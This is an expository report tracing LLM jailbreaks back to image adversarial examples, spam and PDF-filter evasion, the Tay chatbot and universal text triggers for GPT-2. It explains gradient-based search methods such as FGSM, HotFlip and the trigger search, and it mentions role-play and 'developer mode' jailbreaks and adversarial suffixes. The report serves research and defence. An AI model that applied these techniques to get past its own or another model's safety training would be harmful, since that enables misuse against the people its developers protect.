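# Adversarial examples, universal triggers and the Tay chatbot as precursors of LLM jailbreaks

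## What a jailbreak is and what would count as an earlier case of one

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to comply with a request its safety training taught it to refuse. Users began sharing jailbreaks on social media soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by July 2023 researchers had published systematic studies of why they work.

Several failures that resemble LLM jailbreaks came before them. In 2013 researchers found that changes to a picture too small for a person to notice could make an image classifier label it wrongly. In March 2016 Twitter users got Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, to post abuse. In 2019 a short string of words made GPT-2, an early OpenAI text generator, produce racist text. Whether any of these was an early jailbreak depends on how a jailbreak is defined, which in turn depends on how developers build a chat model.

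### How developers build a chat model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a series of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again. In the first stage of training, developers feed the model text from across the internet and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gives more probability to the token that actually came next. They calculate these adjustments from the gradient, which describes how the model's loss, a measure of how wrong its output is, changes when the weights change slightly. The loss also has a gradient with respect to the input, which an attacker can use to change the text while leaving the weights fixed.

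This stage produces a base model, which continues text and has no training to follow instructions or refuse. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3, an OpenAI base model, a French prompt asking for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied with three more instructions to write stories, which is a reasonable prediction of what might follow the prompt on a web page.

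Ouyang and colleagues turned GPT-3 into an instruction-following model, InstructGPT, in three steps, with the help of about 40 contractors. First, contractors wrote demonstrations of good responses, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked four to nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts. The team used these rankings to train a reward model, a second network that gives a response a score; the difference between two scores represents the log odds that a person would prefer one response to the other. The last step was reinforcement learning, in which the model answered prompts from a set of 31,000, the reward model scored the answers, and training made high-scoring answers more likely.

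A model that chases the score alone can drift towards answers that the reward model overrates. The team therefore added a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the output probabilities of a reference model. For a prompt x and a response y, this part of the training maximizes

r(x, y) − β log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

where r is the reward model's score, π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the response, π₀(y | x) is the probability that the reference model gives to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The reference in InstructGPT was the model trained on demonstrations, from which the reinforcement learning started, though the team tried GPT-3 itself in that place and saw similar results. They also mixed in some of the original text-prediction training, because reinforcement learning alone had lowered the model's scores on some reading and translation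 tests. Both measures hold the finished model close to earlier stages of its own training. The later stages are also small beside the first: for the largest InstructGPT, the demonstration and reinforcement learning runs together took less than 2% of the computation that had gone into GPT-3.

Ouyang and colleagues did not train InstructGPT to refuse harmful requests. They knew that helpfulness and harmlessness could conflict, but they prioritized helpfulness during training and left refusals to later work. They write that perhaps the greatest limitation of their models is that the models follow instructions in most cases, even when doing so could cause harm. When told to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT wrote more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. Users could usually get harmful output by asking for it, without a jailbreak.

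Safety training teaches a model to refuse some requests. At Anthropic, another developer, crowdworkers compared pairs of responses to produce two sets of training data. For the first, they picked the more helpful response. For the second, they wrote prompts meant to draw out harmful text and picked the less harmful response. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) reports that a model trained on both sets was significantly less harmful than one trained only on the first. It also often refused to answer controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could keep giving evasive answers for the rest of the conversation, because the crowdworkers had rewarded evasion.

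Bai and colleagues then replaced the human labels for harm with feedback from an AI. A model trained only to be helpful answers a harmful prompt, criticizes its answer against one of roughly ten written principles, and rewrites it. Developers train a second model on the rewrites. That model produces pairs of responses to harmful prompts, and a language model judges which response in each pair better fits a principle. Developers train a preference model on these judgments and on human judgments of helpfulness. The preference model does the same job as the reward model in InstructGPT, and reinforcement learning follows as before. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant, which explains its objections when it declines, to assistants trained on human labels for harm.

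Under either kind of feedback a refusal is a piece of text, which the model generates token by token like any other response. The material for the forbidden answer is still there. "It's not as if you're removing the information about how to build bombs," the computer scientist Sameer Singh remarks in Science News' *AI chatbots can be tricked into misbehaving. Can scientists stop it?*

### The definition of a jailbreak

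*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the definition of a jailbreak that best suits a comparison with older cases. It starts from a prompt P that asks for a restricted behaviour, meaning one that safety training taught the model to avoid. A jailbreak attack submits a changed prompt P' in an attempt to get an on-topic response to P. In the paper's running example, P asks for the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The attack succeeds if the model, given P', names tools, and fails if the model refuses. The paper classes the outcome as unclear if the model misreads P' or goes off topic.

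"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" does not score answers for quality or accuracy, though it notes that jailbroken answers often looked informative and correct. It does check that the models normally refuse its prompts. When a set of 32 harmful prompts was sent unchanged, OpenAI's GPT-4 gave an on-topic answer 3% of the time and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 never did. A jailbreak in this sense therefore requires a model that is able to answer a request but would normally refuse it.

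Other definitions are broader. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, counts as a jailbreak any direct prompt meant to get around restrictions on a model's outputs, including those set by a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's text. The rest of this report uses the narrower sense, in which the restriction comes from training.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker can see. An attacker with white-box access can see the model's weights and gradients, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs, as any visitor to a chat website does. NIST uses "gray-box" for cases in between, such as when the attacker knows a model's architecture but not its parameters. Wei and colleagues gave their attacker black-box access through a chat interface and did not allow changes to the system prompt or to earlier messages. White-box access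 to one model can also help an attack on a closed one, because the attacker can build the attack on an open model and then try it on the closed model. An attack transfers if it succeeds on a model other than the one it was built on.

Wei and colleagues hypothesize that jailbreaks have two causes. The first is competing objectives, where a prompt sets the model's text-prediction or instruction-following training against its safety training. The second is mismatched generalization, where the model's abilities extend to inputs that its safety training does not cover. NIST has since adopted these as its two headings for jailbreaks that people write by hand.

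### The older cases

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* for inputs deliberately altered so that a model gets them wrong. Ingram (2016) reported Tay's abuse in the business press within a day, in *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) steered GPT-2 with a universal adversarial trigger, a short token sequence that pushes a model towards a chosen output whatever text it is joined to.

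| Date | System | Event |
|---|---|---|
| December 2013 | Image classifiers | Szegedy and colleagues show that hardly perceptible changes to an image cause wrong labels, and that many of the altered images also fool other networks |
| 23 March 2016 | Tay | The chatbot posts racist and sexist messages in response to users' questions, as Ingram reports the next day |
| August 2019 | GPT-2 | Wallace and colleagues publish a trigger for racist text, found on a small version of the model, that also works on a larger one |
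| From November 2022 | ChatGPT | Users get past refusals with role play and claims of a special "developer mode", according to Science News |
| July 2023 | GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3 | Wei and colleagues trace jailbreaks to competing objectives and mismatched generalization |
| 27 July 2023 | Open models, then ChatGPT, Bard and Claude | Matt Fredrikson of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues post an automated method for finding adversarial suffixes, which Science News describes |

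An adversarial suffix is a string of text, found by automated search, that is added to the end of a request to make a safety-trained model comply. Fredrikson's team found suffixes using open models, then pasted them into commercial chatbots, where they worked until the developers updated their systems.

Attacks on learned classifiers predate the earliest entry in the table. NIST traces them to theoretical work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to studies of spam filters in 2004. In 2013, Szegedy's group showed the problem in deep neural networks, which include language models.

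### Four comparisons

Published accounts disagree on how closely these events are related. Science News presents the suffix attack as a descendant of the 2013 work on images, and NIST puts the suffixes and the GPT-2 triggers in the same class. Wei and colleagues distinguish jailbreaks from most of the earlier literature. Part of the disagreement disappears if one considers separately how the attack was found, what inside the system made it possible, what kind of harm was involved, and whether developers had trained the system to refuse.

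Jailbreaks have been found in different ways. Gradient-guided computer searches produced the 2023 jailbreak suffixes, as well as the earlier altered images and GPT-2 trigger. People found the ChatGPT jailbreaks of late 2022 by typing prompts and seeing what happened, which is closer to what Tay's users did. An older case can therefore closely resemble one kind of jailbreak and have little in common with another.

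Two systems can fail in the same way for different reasons, so similar methods are little evidence of a similar cause. Szegedy and colleagues explained their result as a failure of the smoothness assumption that a tiny change to an image does not change its label. Competing objectives and mismatched generalization both concern how one stage of training relates to another, but a classifier trained once for one task has no separate stages. For Tay, we first need to know whether users only prompted the system or also changed what it had learned by feeding it chosen text, which is data poisoning. The evidence about jailbreaks is also weaker for cause than for the other points of comparison. Wei and colleagues could confirm their two hypotheses only indirectly, because the companies keep the models' details private, and Science News reports that it is unclear why the suffixes work.

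An adversarial example harms people who rely on a system by causing it to make a mistake. In the standard illustration, a classifier labels a school bus an ostrich. A jailbreak may instead cause harm by getting a correct answer. Wei and colleagues describe this difference as eliciting unsafe capabilities rather than causing errors. NIST calls the first kind of attack an integrity violation, which forces a system to perform badly at its intended task, and the second misuse enablement, which gets around limits that the owner has set on the system's use. The second category is new in NIST's treatment of generative systems. Racist text from Tay or GPT-2 fits neither description well. It is not a wrong label and doesn't give anyone a dangerous skill, but it can hurt the people who read it, and modern safety training covers it.

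The last comparison is the strictest. If a jailbreak has to get past a trained refusal, a system without one cannot be jailbroken, however badly it behaves. That excludes the image classifiers of 2013 and GPT-2, which was a base model, and it would exclude InstructGPT too. Used alone, this test would rule out the older cases by definition. But it leaves open whether they had the other elements of a jailbreak, and whether someone who studied those elements could have predicted what would happen once developers added refusals.

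### The question at stake

Whether researchers could have studied jailbreaks before capable instruction-following models existed is part of a wider debate about method in alignment research, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Ouyang and colleagues describe earlier alignment research as rather abstract, focused on theory, small synthetic problems and public language datasets. They preferred to improve models that customers were already using, because this shows quickly what works. They concede that this approach does not directly address problems that occur only in superhuman systems. Jailbreaks of capable chat models may have been the same type of problem for researchers in 2016 or 2019, impossible to observe until those models existed.

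Wei and colleagues give evidence both for and against the value of early study. They found that certain jailbreaks worked on GPT-4 but failed on the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, which could not understand the disguised requests, and they concluded that some vulnerabilities "only emerge at sufficient scale". But they also think competing objectives probably stem from the training objective, whatever the size of the model or its dataset, and a training objective is a formula that someone can examine before any large model exists. The best evidence for early study would be an older or smaller system that failed through one of the two causes they identify. The case for it would be weakest if those causes required abilities that no such system had.

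## How small changes to an image mislead a classifier

An image classifier takes in the brightness of every pixel and gives a score to each label on a fixed list. Its answer is the label with the highest score. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change to an image that would produce a wrong answer of their choosing. For an image x and a target label l, they searched for the change r that minimizes

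c · |r| + loss(x + r, l)

while keeping every pixel within its normal range of brightness. The loss here measures how far the classifier is from answering l, so it falls as the classifier becomes more confident in the wrong label. The other term charges for the size of the change, and repeating the search with different values of c turns up the smallest change that works. Each search follows the gradient with respect to the pixels, which requires white-box access.

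The team tried this on classifiers of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset; on AlexNet, a network trained on photographs from the ImageNet collection; and on a network of about a billion parameters trained on 10 million images from YouTube. They found an adversarial example for every image they tested. One of the digit classifiers mislabeled only 1.6% of ordinary test digits but every altered digit, though the typical pixel's value had changed by only about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Random noise did much less damage. Even when it made digits hardly readable to a person, about half were still classified correctly.

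The altered digits also fooled networks that had not been used to find them. Depending on the pair of networks, between 2% and 87% of the examples made for one caused errors in another, with the highest rate between two versions of the same simple linear classifier. To test whether the networks failed alike because they had learned from the same images, the team split the MNIST training set in half and trained networks on separate halves. Examples made for a network trained on one half caused errors 5% to 8% of the time in networks trained on the other. When the team enlarged the changes to 0.1, the rate rose to between 22% and 50%, while random noise of that size caused errors less than 3% of the time.

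### Earlier attacks on spam and malware filters

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, object to histories of the field that begin with deep networks. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that changing a few words could get a message past a linear spam filter while keeping the message readable. Spammers used similar methods, misspelling words that filters associated with spam and adding words typical of ordinary mail. In 2005 they began to put the message inside an attached picture, where a text filter could not read it. When developers responded with software that extracts text from pictures, spammers added noise to the pictures. A 2006 paper by Barreno and colleagues sorted attacks on learning systems by whether the attacker tampers with the training data or only with the inputs to a trained model.

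Biggio, Corona and colleagues arrived at gradient search at about the same time as Szegedy's team, in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, presented in 2013 and posted online in 2017. Their main target was a detector of malicious PDF files that counted how often each of about 100 keywords appeared in a file's structure. Removing content can break a PDF, so they allowed the attacker only to add keywords. Five to ten additions were nearly always enough to get a malicious file past a linear version of the detector when it was set to flag 0.5% of harmless files by mistake. The altered file still has to work as malware, much as someone writing a jailbreak prompt still has to ask for the thing the model refuses.

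They then tested an attacker who could not see inside the detector. This attacker collected 100 files, had the detector label them, trained a substitute on those labels and attacked the substitute. The attack was only slightly less effective.

Detectors built from neural networks seemed much harder to evade at first. Their scores barely changed across large areas, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stalled. Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the altered file towards known harmless files, and the search then succeeded. Researchers would later make the same mistake with defences for image classifiers, treating a stalled attack as a sign of security.

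### One step along the gradient

Szegedy's method runs a separate optimization for each image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single calculation, the fast gradient sign method:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

J is the loss of a model with weights θ on an image x whose correct label is y, and ∇ₓ J is the gradient of that loss with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only whether each entry of the gradient is positive or negative, so every pixel changes by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction increases the loss.

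With ε = 0.25, which leaves MNIST digits readable, the method gave a simple linear classifier an error rate of 99.9%. A maxout network, a type of deep network, misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. With ε = 0.1, a similar network had an error rate of 87.15% on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes.

The method came from Goodfellow and colleagues' theory that deep networks fail because they are too linear. Researchers had previously suspected that the cause was extreme non-linearity. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, giving a score w·x. If an attacker adds a change η to the input, the score changes by w·η. If each entry of η can be at most ε in size, the attacker changes the score most by giving every entry size ε and the same sign as its weight. The score then rises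 by ε × m × n, where n is the number of inputs and m is the mean absolute weight.

Suppose a classifier has 1,000 inputs, a mean absolute weight of 0.1 and ε = 0.01. An attacker can shift the score by 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 1 without changing any input by more than 0.01. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight has a size of 0.1, choosing the sign of each change at random typically shifts the score by about 0.03. With 100,000 inputs, the attacker's shift grows to 100 and the random one to about 0.3. A classifier can therefore tolerate heavy random noise and still fail under a much smaller change chosen by an attacker.

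Deep networks are not linear, but designers choose components that behave almost linearly because they are easier to train. The theory also offers an explanation for transfer. If two networks learn similar weights from similar data, a change designed to mislead one will tend to mislead the other. Goodfellow's team made examples for a maxout network and tested them on two simpler classifiers, one linear and one much less linear. When the maxout network and the linear classifier were both wrong, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. For the less linear classifier, the figure was 54.3%. The team concluded that linear behaviour was a major cause of transfer, though it did not account for every shared mistake.

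A later test contradicted part of the linear theory. Many networks divide the possible inputs into regions and are linear within each one. If the theory held exactly, an image and its altered copy should lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lie in different regions, and that networks are less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The paper treats these results as a refutation of the theory. They do refute the strict version, but many small changes can still add up across a boundary between regions, so the arithmetic above may explain a good deal even when the network is not linear between the two images.

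### Explanations based on features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) starts from the features in the training data, where a feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number, such as how furry the image looks. In a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, so that the average of y · f(x) is above zero. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each image. Some useful features are fragile. They predict the label well in ordinary images, but a change too small to see can reverse them.

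Ordinary training rewards a classifier for accuracy, so it learns any feature that helps, including patterns people can't see. On this account, an adversarial example misleads the classifier by reversing fragile features while leaving the ones people use unchanged.

To test this, Ilyas's team built a training set in which only the fragile features matched the assigned label. They took an image, say of a dog, chose another class, such as cat, and altered the image slightly until a standard classifier classified it as a cat. They then added it to the new set with the label "cat". To a person, the whole set looks mislabelled. In one version they chose the new class at random, and in another they used a fixed rule, such as relabelling every dog as a cat. They trained a new classifier on the set and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled images.

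| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on ordinary images from a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new label set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score about 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed-rule result is lower than the random-label result, but it is better evidence. With random labels, the altered images can contain a little visible information about the new class, and a classifier could learn from that. Under the fixed rule, the visible features point strongly to the wrong class, so a classifier that relied on them would do worse than chance. The classifier scored 43.7%, so it must have learned something about real cats, for example, from images that look like dogs.

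The same idea explains transfer, since two classifiers trained on similar data tend to learn the same fragile features. Ilyas's team trained five network designs on the fixed-rule set, and the designs that learned most from it were also fooled most often by examples made for the original classifier.

Fragile features do not explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues cite Preetum Nakkiran, who built some that do not use these features and do not transfer to other classifiers. A new classifier learns nothing from training on them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one set of weights.

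Newer explanations involve superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Activating one feature therefore slightly activates others. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that an attacker slightly changes many unrelated features at once, each of which moves the target feature a little. That would explain why the changes to the image look like noise. They conclude that superposition is at least one cause and might be the main one. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) makes the more limited claim that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but is not necessary.

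The two accounts may describe the same failure at different points. When developers train a classifier on adversarial examples, superposition decreases. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) suggests that this happens because the classifier drops its fragile features, leaving fewer to store. In an artificial dataset where the researchers had chosen in advance which features were fragile, the classifier dropped exactly those features. Researchers still have no generally accepted explanation for the failure, even after more than a decade of work with known weights, known data and a precise definition of failure.

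### One change that works on many images

The attacks described so far compute a new change for each image. A linear classifier with two labels doesn't require this, because the best change depends only on the weights, and the same pattern shifts the classifier's score in the same direction for every image. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that a single pattern can also fool a deep network on most images.

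The method builds a single pattern by going through a set of images one at a time. It skips any image for which the current pattern already changes the classifier's answer. For each of the others, it computes the smallest extra change that would change the answer, adds it to the pattern, and trims the result to stay within a size limit. It repeats this until the pattern fools the classifier on enough of the set. The main experiment limited the pattern to 10 units of brightness per pixel, which is hard to see on images whose brightest pixels are typically around 250.

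The team built patterns for six networks using 10,000 training images, then added each pattern to 50,000 new images. The patterns changed the network's answer on 77.8% to 93.7% of them. A pattern computed from only 500 images changed the answer of GoogLeNet, one of the six, on more than 30% of new images, even though those 500 images could cover at most half of the dataset's 1,000 classes.

The patterns also transferred between networks. A pattern built for one network changed the answers of the other five on between 39.2% and 74.0% of images, and the pattern for VGG-19 fooled each of the others more than 53% of the time. An attacker could therefore prepare one pattern on a public network and add it to any image sent to a private one, with no further computation. The text trigger for GPT-2 and the jailbreak suffixes of 2023 are universal attacks of the same general form.

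These figures count any change of answer as a success, but getting a particular answer is harder. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that when existing methods were used to make examples aimed at a chosen label, another network almost never gave that label. They got much better results by building each example against several networks at once. A jailbreak also needs a specific kind of answer, so it is more comparable to these targeted attacks than to attacks that only need to change the answer.

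Brown and colleagues (2017) dropped the requirement that the change be hard to see. Their adversarial patch is a conspicuous printed image that an attacker can place in a scene to make a classifier report a chosen object, whatever else is in view. Jailbreak prompts are usually just as conspicuous, because their writers don't need to hide them from a human reader.

### Defences and their failures

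The most direct defence is adversarial training, in which developers add correctly labelled adversarial examples to the training data. Szegedy's search was too slow for large-scale adversarial training, but the fast gradient sign method made it practical. Goodfellow's team weighted ordinary and altered digits equally in training, and recomputed the altered ones as the network changed. The maxout network's error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but its average confidence in its mistakes was still 81.4%.

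Madry and colleagues (2017) turned this into a general objective. Developers choose weights θ to minimize

E [ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where Δ is the set of changes that the attacker may make, L is the loss, and E is the average over the training data. The inner part finds the most damaging permitted change to each image, and the outer part trains the network to give the right label in spite of it. As Ilyas and colleagues explain, a network trained this way has a reason to ignore fragile features, which an attacker can turn against it. It can lose some accuracy on ordinary images as a result, because fragile features do help there. The objective also covers only the changes in Δ, so a larger or different change may still succeed.

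Many other defences failed against attacks designed for them. Defensive distillation trains a network on the output probabilities of another network, and existing attacks did badly against it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, attacked it with new search methods and concluded that it was of limited value. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-tested published defences and found that many of them failed. Those defences had disrupted the gradient that attackers follow without removing the adversarial examples. Biggio's team had encountered the same problem in its PDF detectors.

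Researchers now compare defences on RobustBench, a public benchmark. In its best-known setting, the attacker may change each pixel of a CIFAR-10 image by at most 8/255 of the brightness range, about 3%, and a fixed collection of attacks called AutoAttack tries to find a change that works. A copy of the leaderboard in *Initial Query*, a page on Nicholas Carlini's website, ranks a 2023 model first. Trained with 50 million extra synthetic images, it classifies 93.27% of ordinary images correctly but only 71.07% under attack, so it fails on almost three images in ten under changes that most people would not notice. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, which collects benchmark results, also gives 71.1% as the top score in listings dated 2026, though it includes only three models. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe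 defending against such small changes as a "toy" problem that is still largely unsolved.

### What carries over to jailbreaks

Image attacks resemble LLM jailbreaks most closely in method. By 2017 researchers had used gradients to search for inputs that cause a chosen output, found single changes that work on most inputs, and attacked closed systems by developing the attacks on substitute models. The automated jailbreaks of 2023 combine all three methods. The search is harder with text because a pixel can change by 0.01 but a token can only be swapped for another token, which makes the gradient much less useful. Rando and colleagues report that people still find stronger attacks on language models than automated searches do, while the reverse is true for images. Spammers who misspelled words and hid messages in pictures are a better precedent for handwritten jailbreaks than anything in image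 research.

Adversarial examples resemble jailbreaks less closely in their causes. The closest parallel to competing objectives is adversarial training, which gives a classifier a second goal that can conflict with accuracy, but the attacks described here don't exploit that conflict. Mismatched generalization has a closer parallel. Goodfellow's team found that a maxout network confidently classified 98.35% of images of random noise as digits. They trained a network until it made no such errors, but it still failed when they altered the noise by one gradient step. The added training had corrected the network's behaviour on the inputs it covered but not on others close by. In a jailbreak, however, the model's abilities carry over to the unfamiliar input and only its refusal fails to, whereas Goodfellow's network had no useful ability that could have carried over to the noise images.

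Attacks on classifiers and jailbreaks also cause different kinds of harm, which affects how researchers define an attack. If someone replaces a photograph of a cat with one of a dog and the classifier labels it "dog", the classifier is correct. An attack on a classifier therefore has to preserve what the image shows, and limiting the size of the change is a convenient way to require that. Rando and colleagues point out that no such limit makes sense for jailbreaks, because a developer wants the model never to produce harmful output, whatever the prompt. Adversarial training needs a defined set Δ to train against, and no one knows how to define that set for jailbreaks.

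A classifier also isn't trained to withhold any answer. "Ostrich" is an acceptable output, and the classifier gives it when shown an ostrich. The PDF detector is a little more like a chatbot trained to refuse, since its job is to block things, but it blocks the attacker's own file and holds no forbidden knowledge that an attacker could extract. The experiments did give developers a reason to doubt that a trained refusal would hold, because the defences that failed were also behaviours that networks had learned from examples, and attackers had found exceptions by searching for them.

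## How a fixed string of words could steer GPT-2

Gradient attacks work less well on text because tokens, unlike pixels, can't change by small amounts. A language model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that the rest of the network processes, and an attacker with white-box access can use gradients to adjust those numbers. But the resulting numbers usually don't match any token's embedding, so the attacker can't enter them as text.

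He and Glass measured how much this matters in *Detecting egregious responses in neural sequence-to-sequence models* (2018). They trained a dialogue model on chat logs in which people help each other with Ubuntu, an operating system, and collected 500 ordinary replies it gave to test messages. They then searched for inputs that would produce those replies. When the search could set the embeddings to any values, it succeeded for 95% of the replies. A second search adjusted the vectors that identify words, with a penalty that pushed them towards real words, and succeeded for 63.4%. When He and Glass replaced those vectors with the words they most resembled, none of the inputs worked.

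### Estimating the effect of a swap

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, kept the gradient but used it only to compare real tokens. At each position, the model's input is a row of zeros with a single 1 that marks the token there. The loss therefore has a gradient entry for every token that could stand there instead. To estimate what happens when token b replaces token a, the method subtracts one entry from the other:

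change in loss ≈ ∂J/∂x(b) − ∂J/∂x(a)

One run of the model and one gradient calculation are enough to estimate how every possible swap at every position would change the loss, whereas testing the swaps would take a separate run for each. The estimate assumes the loss changes linearly between the current token and its replacement. The fast gradient sign method makes the same approximation for pixels, but over a much smaller distance.

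Ebrahimi's team first swapped characters in news articles that a classifier sorted into four topics. In one article, changing one letter of "mood" switched the classifier's label from "World" (57% confidence) to "Sci/Tech" (95% confidence). When the attack could change up to 10% of an article's characters, it made the classifier give a wrong answer with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of articles. The changes hardly affected people, whose median accuracy was 87.49% on the original articles and 85.71% on the altered ones.

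Swapping whole words worked much less well, because a new word often changes a sentence's meaning, and the model should then change its answer. The team therefore swapped words only if they had similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and it did not replace common function words. Under these rules, it fooled a film-review classifier on only 41 examples, 2% of those the classifier had labelled correctly. Researchers got much larger effects by adding to the text instead of editing it.

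### Misleading sentences and hostile replies

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, attacked models that answer questions about a paragraph from Wikipedia. The questions came from SQuAD, a dataset in which every answer is text copied from the paragraph. Their program changed key words in the question, generated a fake answer of the right type and combined the two into a statement. Crowdworkers corrected the grammar, and the program added the sentence to the end of the paragraph. For a question about which city Tesla moved to in 1880, the added sentence might be "Tadakatsu moved to Chicago in 1881."

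Across sixteen published models, the average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. When Jia and Liang added one such sentence at random rather than the most damaging one, people's scores fell by only 3.4 points. In the four models the pair studied most closely, 96.6% of the errors were answers taken from the added sentence. The models failed to respond to changes that reversed the meaning, a weakness Jia and Liang call overstability. Image classifiers have the opposite weakness of being too sensitive to changes that don't matter.

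A second attack added ten words of gibberish instead of a grammatical sentence. A program tried combinations of common English words and words from the question, and kept whichever hurt performance most. These strings cut the average F1 score of four models to 6.7%, but they transferred less well than the grammatical sentences did.

Jia and Liang also retrained one model on examples of the first attack. Its F1 score under that attack rose from 34.8% to 70.4%. When they moved the misleading sentence to the start of the paragraph and used different invented answers, the score was only 39.2%. The model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers.

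Tianxing He and James Glass looked for inputs that produced unacceptable replies, such as insults and threats, rather than the wrong answers sought in earlier attacks. An assistant should not threaten a user no matter what the user types, so they dropped the requirement that an attack stay close to some ordinary input. Rando and colleagues later made the same argument about jailbreaks.

Tianxing He and James Glass wrote a list of 1,000 hostile replies and searched for inputs that would produce them. At each position in the input, their program used the gradient to pick 100 promising words, tested them all and kept the best. It went over the whole input repeatedly until nothing improved. They ran the search on models trained on three collections: the Ubuntu chats, friendly telephone conversations and film subtitles. When the models always chose the most probable next word, the search found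 no input that produced a hostile reply from the Ubuntu or telephone models. It succeeded for 3% to 6.6% of the list on the subtitle models, whose training data contained plenty of abuse.

Chatbots often pick words at random in proportion to their probabilities, so a reply can appear without being the most probable one. He and Glass also counted the search as successful when the model gave a hostile reply at least as high an average probability per word as it gave real replies in test data. They accepted only inputs that a language model rated about as likely as ordinary sentences. By this measure, the search succeeded for about 49% of the hostile replies on the Ubuntu models, 19% on the telephone models and 60% on the subtitle models. When every word in the reply had to reach the threshold, the rates were about 10%, zero and 9%.

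These rates are a poor guide to how often a user would see such a reply. The threshold for one Ubuntu model was a probability of about 1 in 52 per word. A three-word reply that just met it would come up about once in 7 million tries, counting the marker that ends the reply. Any particular friendly reply of the same length and probability per word would be just as rare. The result shows that the models did not give hostile replies lower probabilities than suitable ones.

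More than 70% of the hostile replies that passed the stricter test on the Ubuntu data appeared nowhere in the training text, even inside a longer sentence, so copying does not explain them. Ubuntu users often write about "killing" a program and sometimes make joking threats, and the model had generalized from these to a plain threat. He and Glass concluded that training had shown the models "what to say" but not "what not to say". Safety training tries to teach models the second of these.

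### The search for a universal trigger

He and Glass searched for a separate input for each reply. Wallace and colleagues wanted a single trigger that would work on any input from a dataset, as Moosavi-Dezfooli's universal perturbations do for images. They looked for the trigger t* that minimizes

E [ L(ỹ, f(t*; t)) ]

where t is a text from the dataset, t*; t is the trigger joined to that text, f gives the model's output, ỹ is the output the attacker wants, L is the loss and E is the average over the dataset. HotFlip picks the swap that most increases the loss on the correct label. Wallace's team used the same kind of estimate to reduce the loss on a label of their choice.

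The search starts with a filler such as "the the the". It joins this to a batch of texts, runs the model and averages the gradient of the loss with respect to each trigger token's embedding. If e is the embedding of the current token and ∇L is that average gradient, the predicted effect of replacing e with another token's embedding e′ is

(e′ − e) · ∇L

The most promising replacement is the token with the lowest result. Suppose that embeddings had only two numbers, that the current token's embedding was (1, 0) and that the gradient was (0.5, −1). With three other tokens in the vocabulary, the calculation would be:

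| Candidate | Difference from (1, 0) | Predicted change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | −1 × 0.5 + 1 × (−1) = −1.5 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 × 0.5 + 1 × (−1) = −1 |
| (2, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 × 0.5 + 0 × (−1) = +0.5 |

The first candidate has the largest predicted fall in the loss, so it ranks first. Ranking a whole vocabulary this way takes less computation than running the model once.

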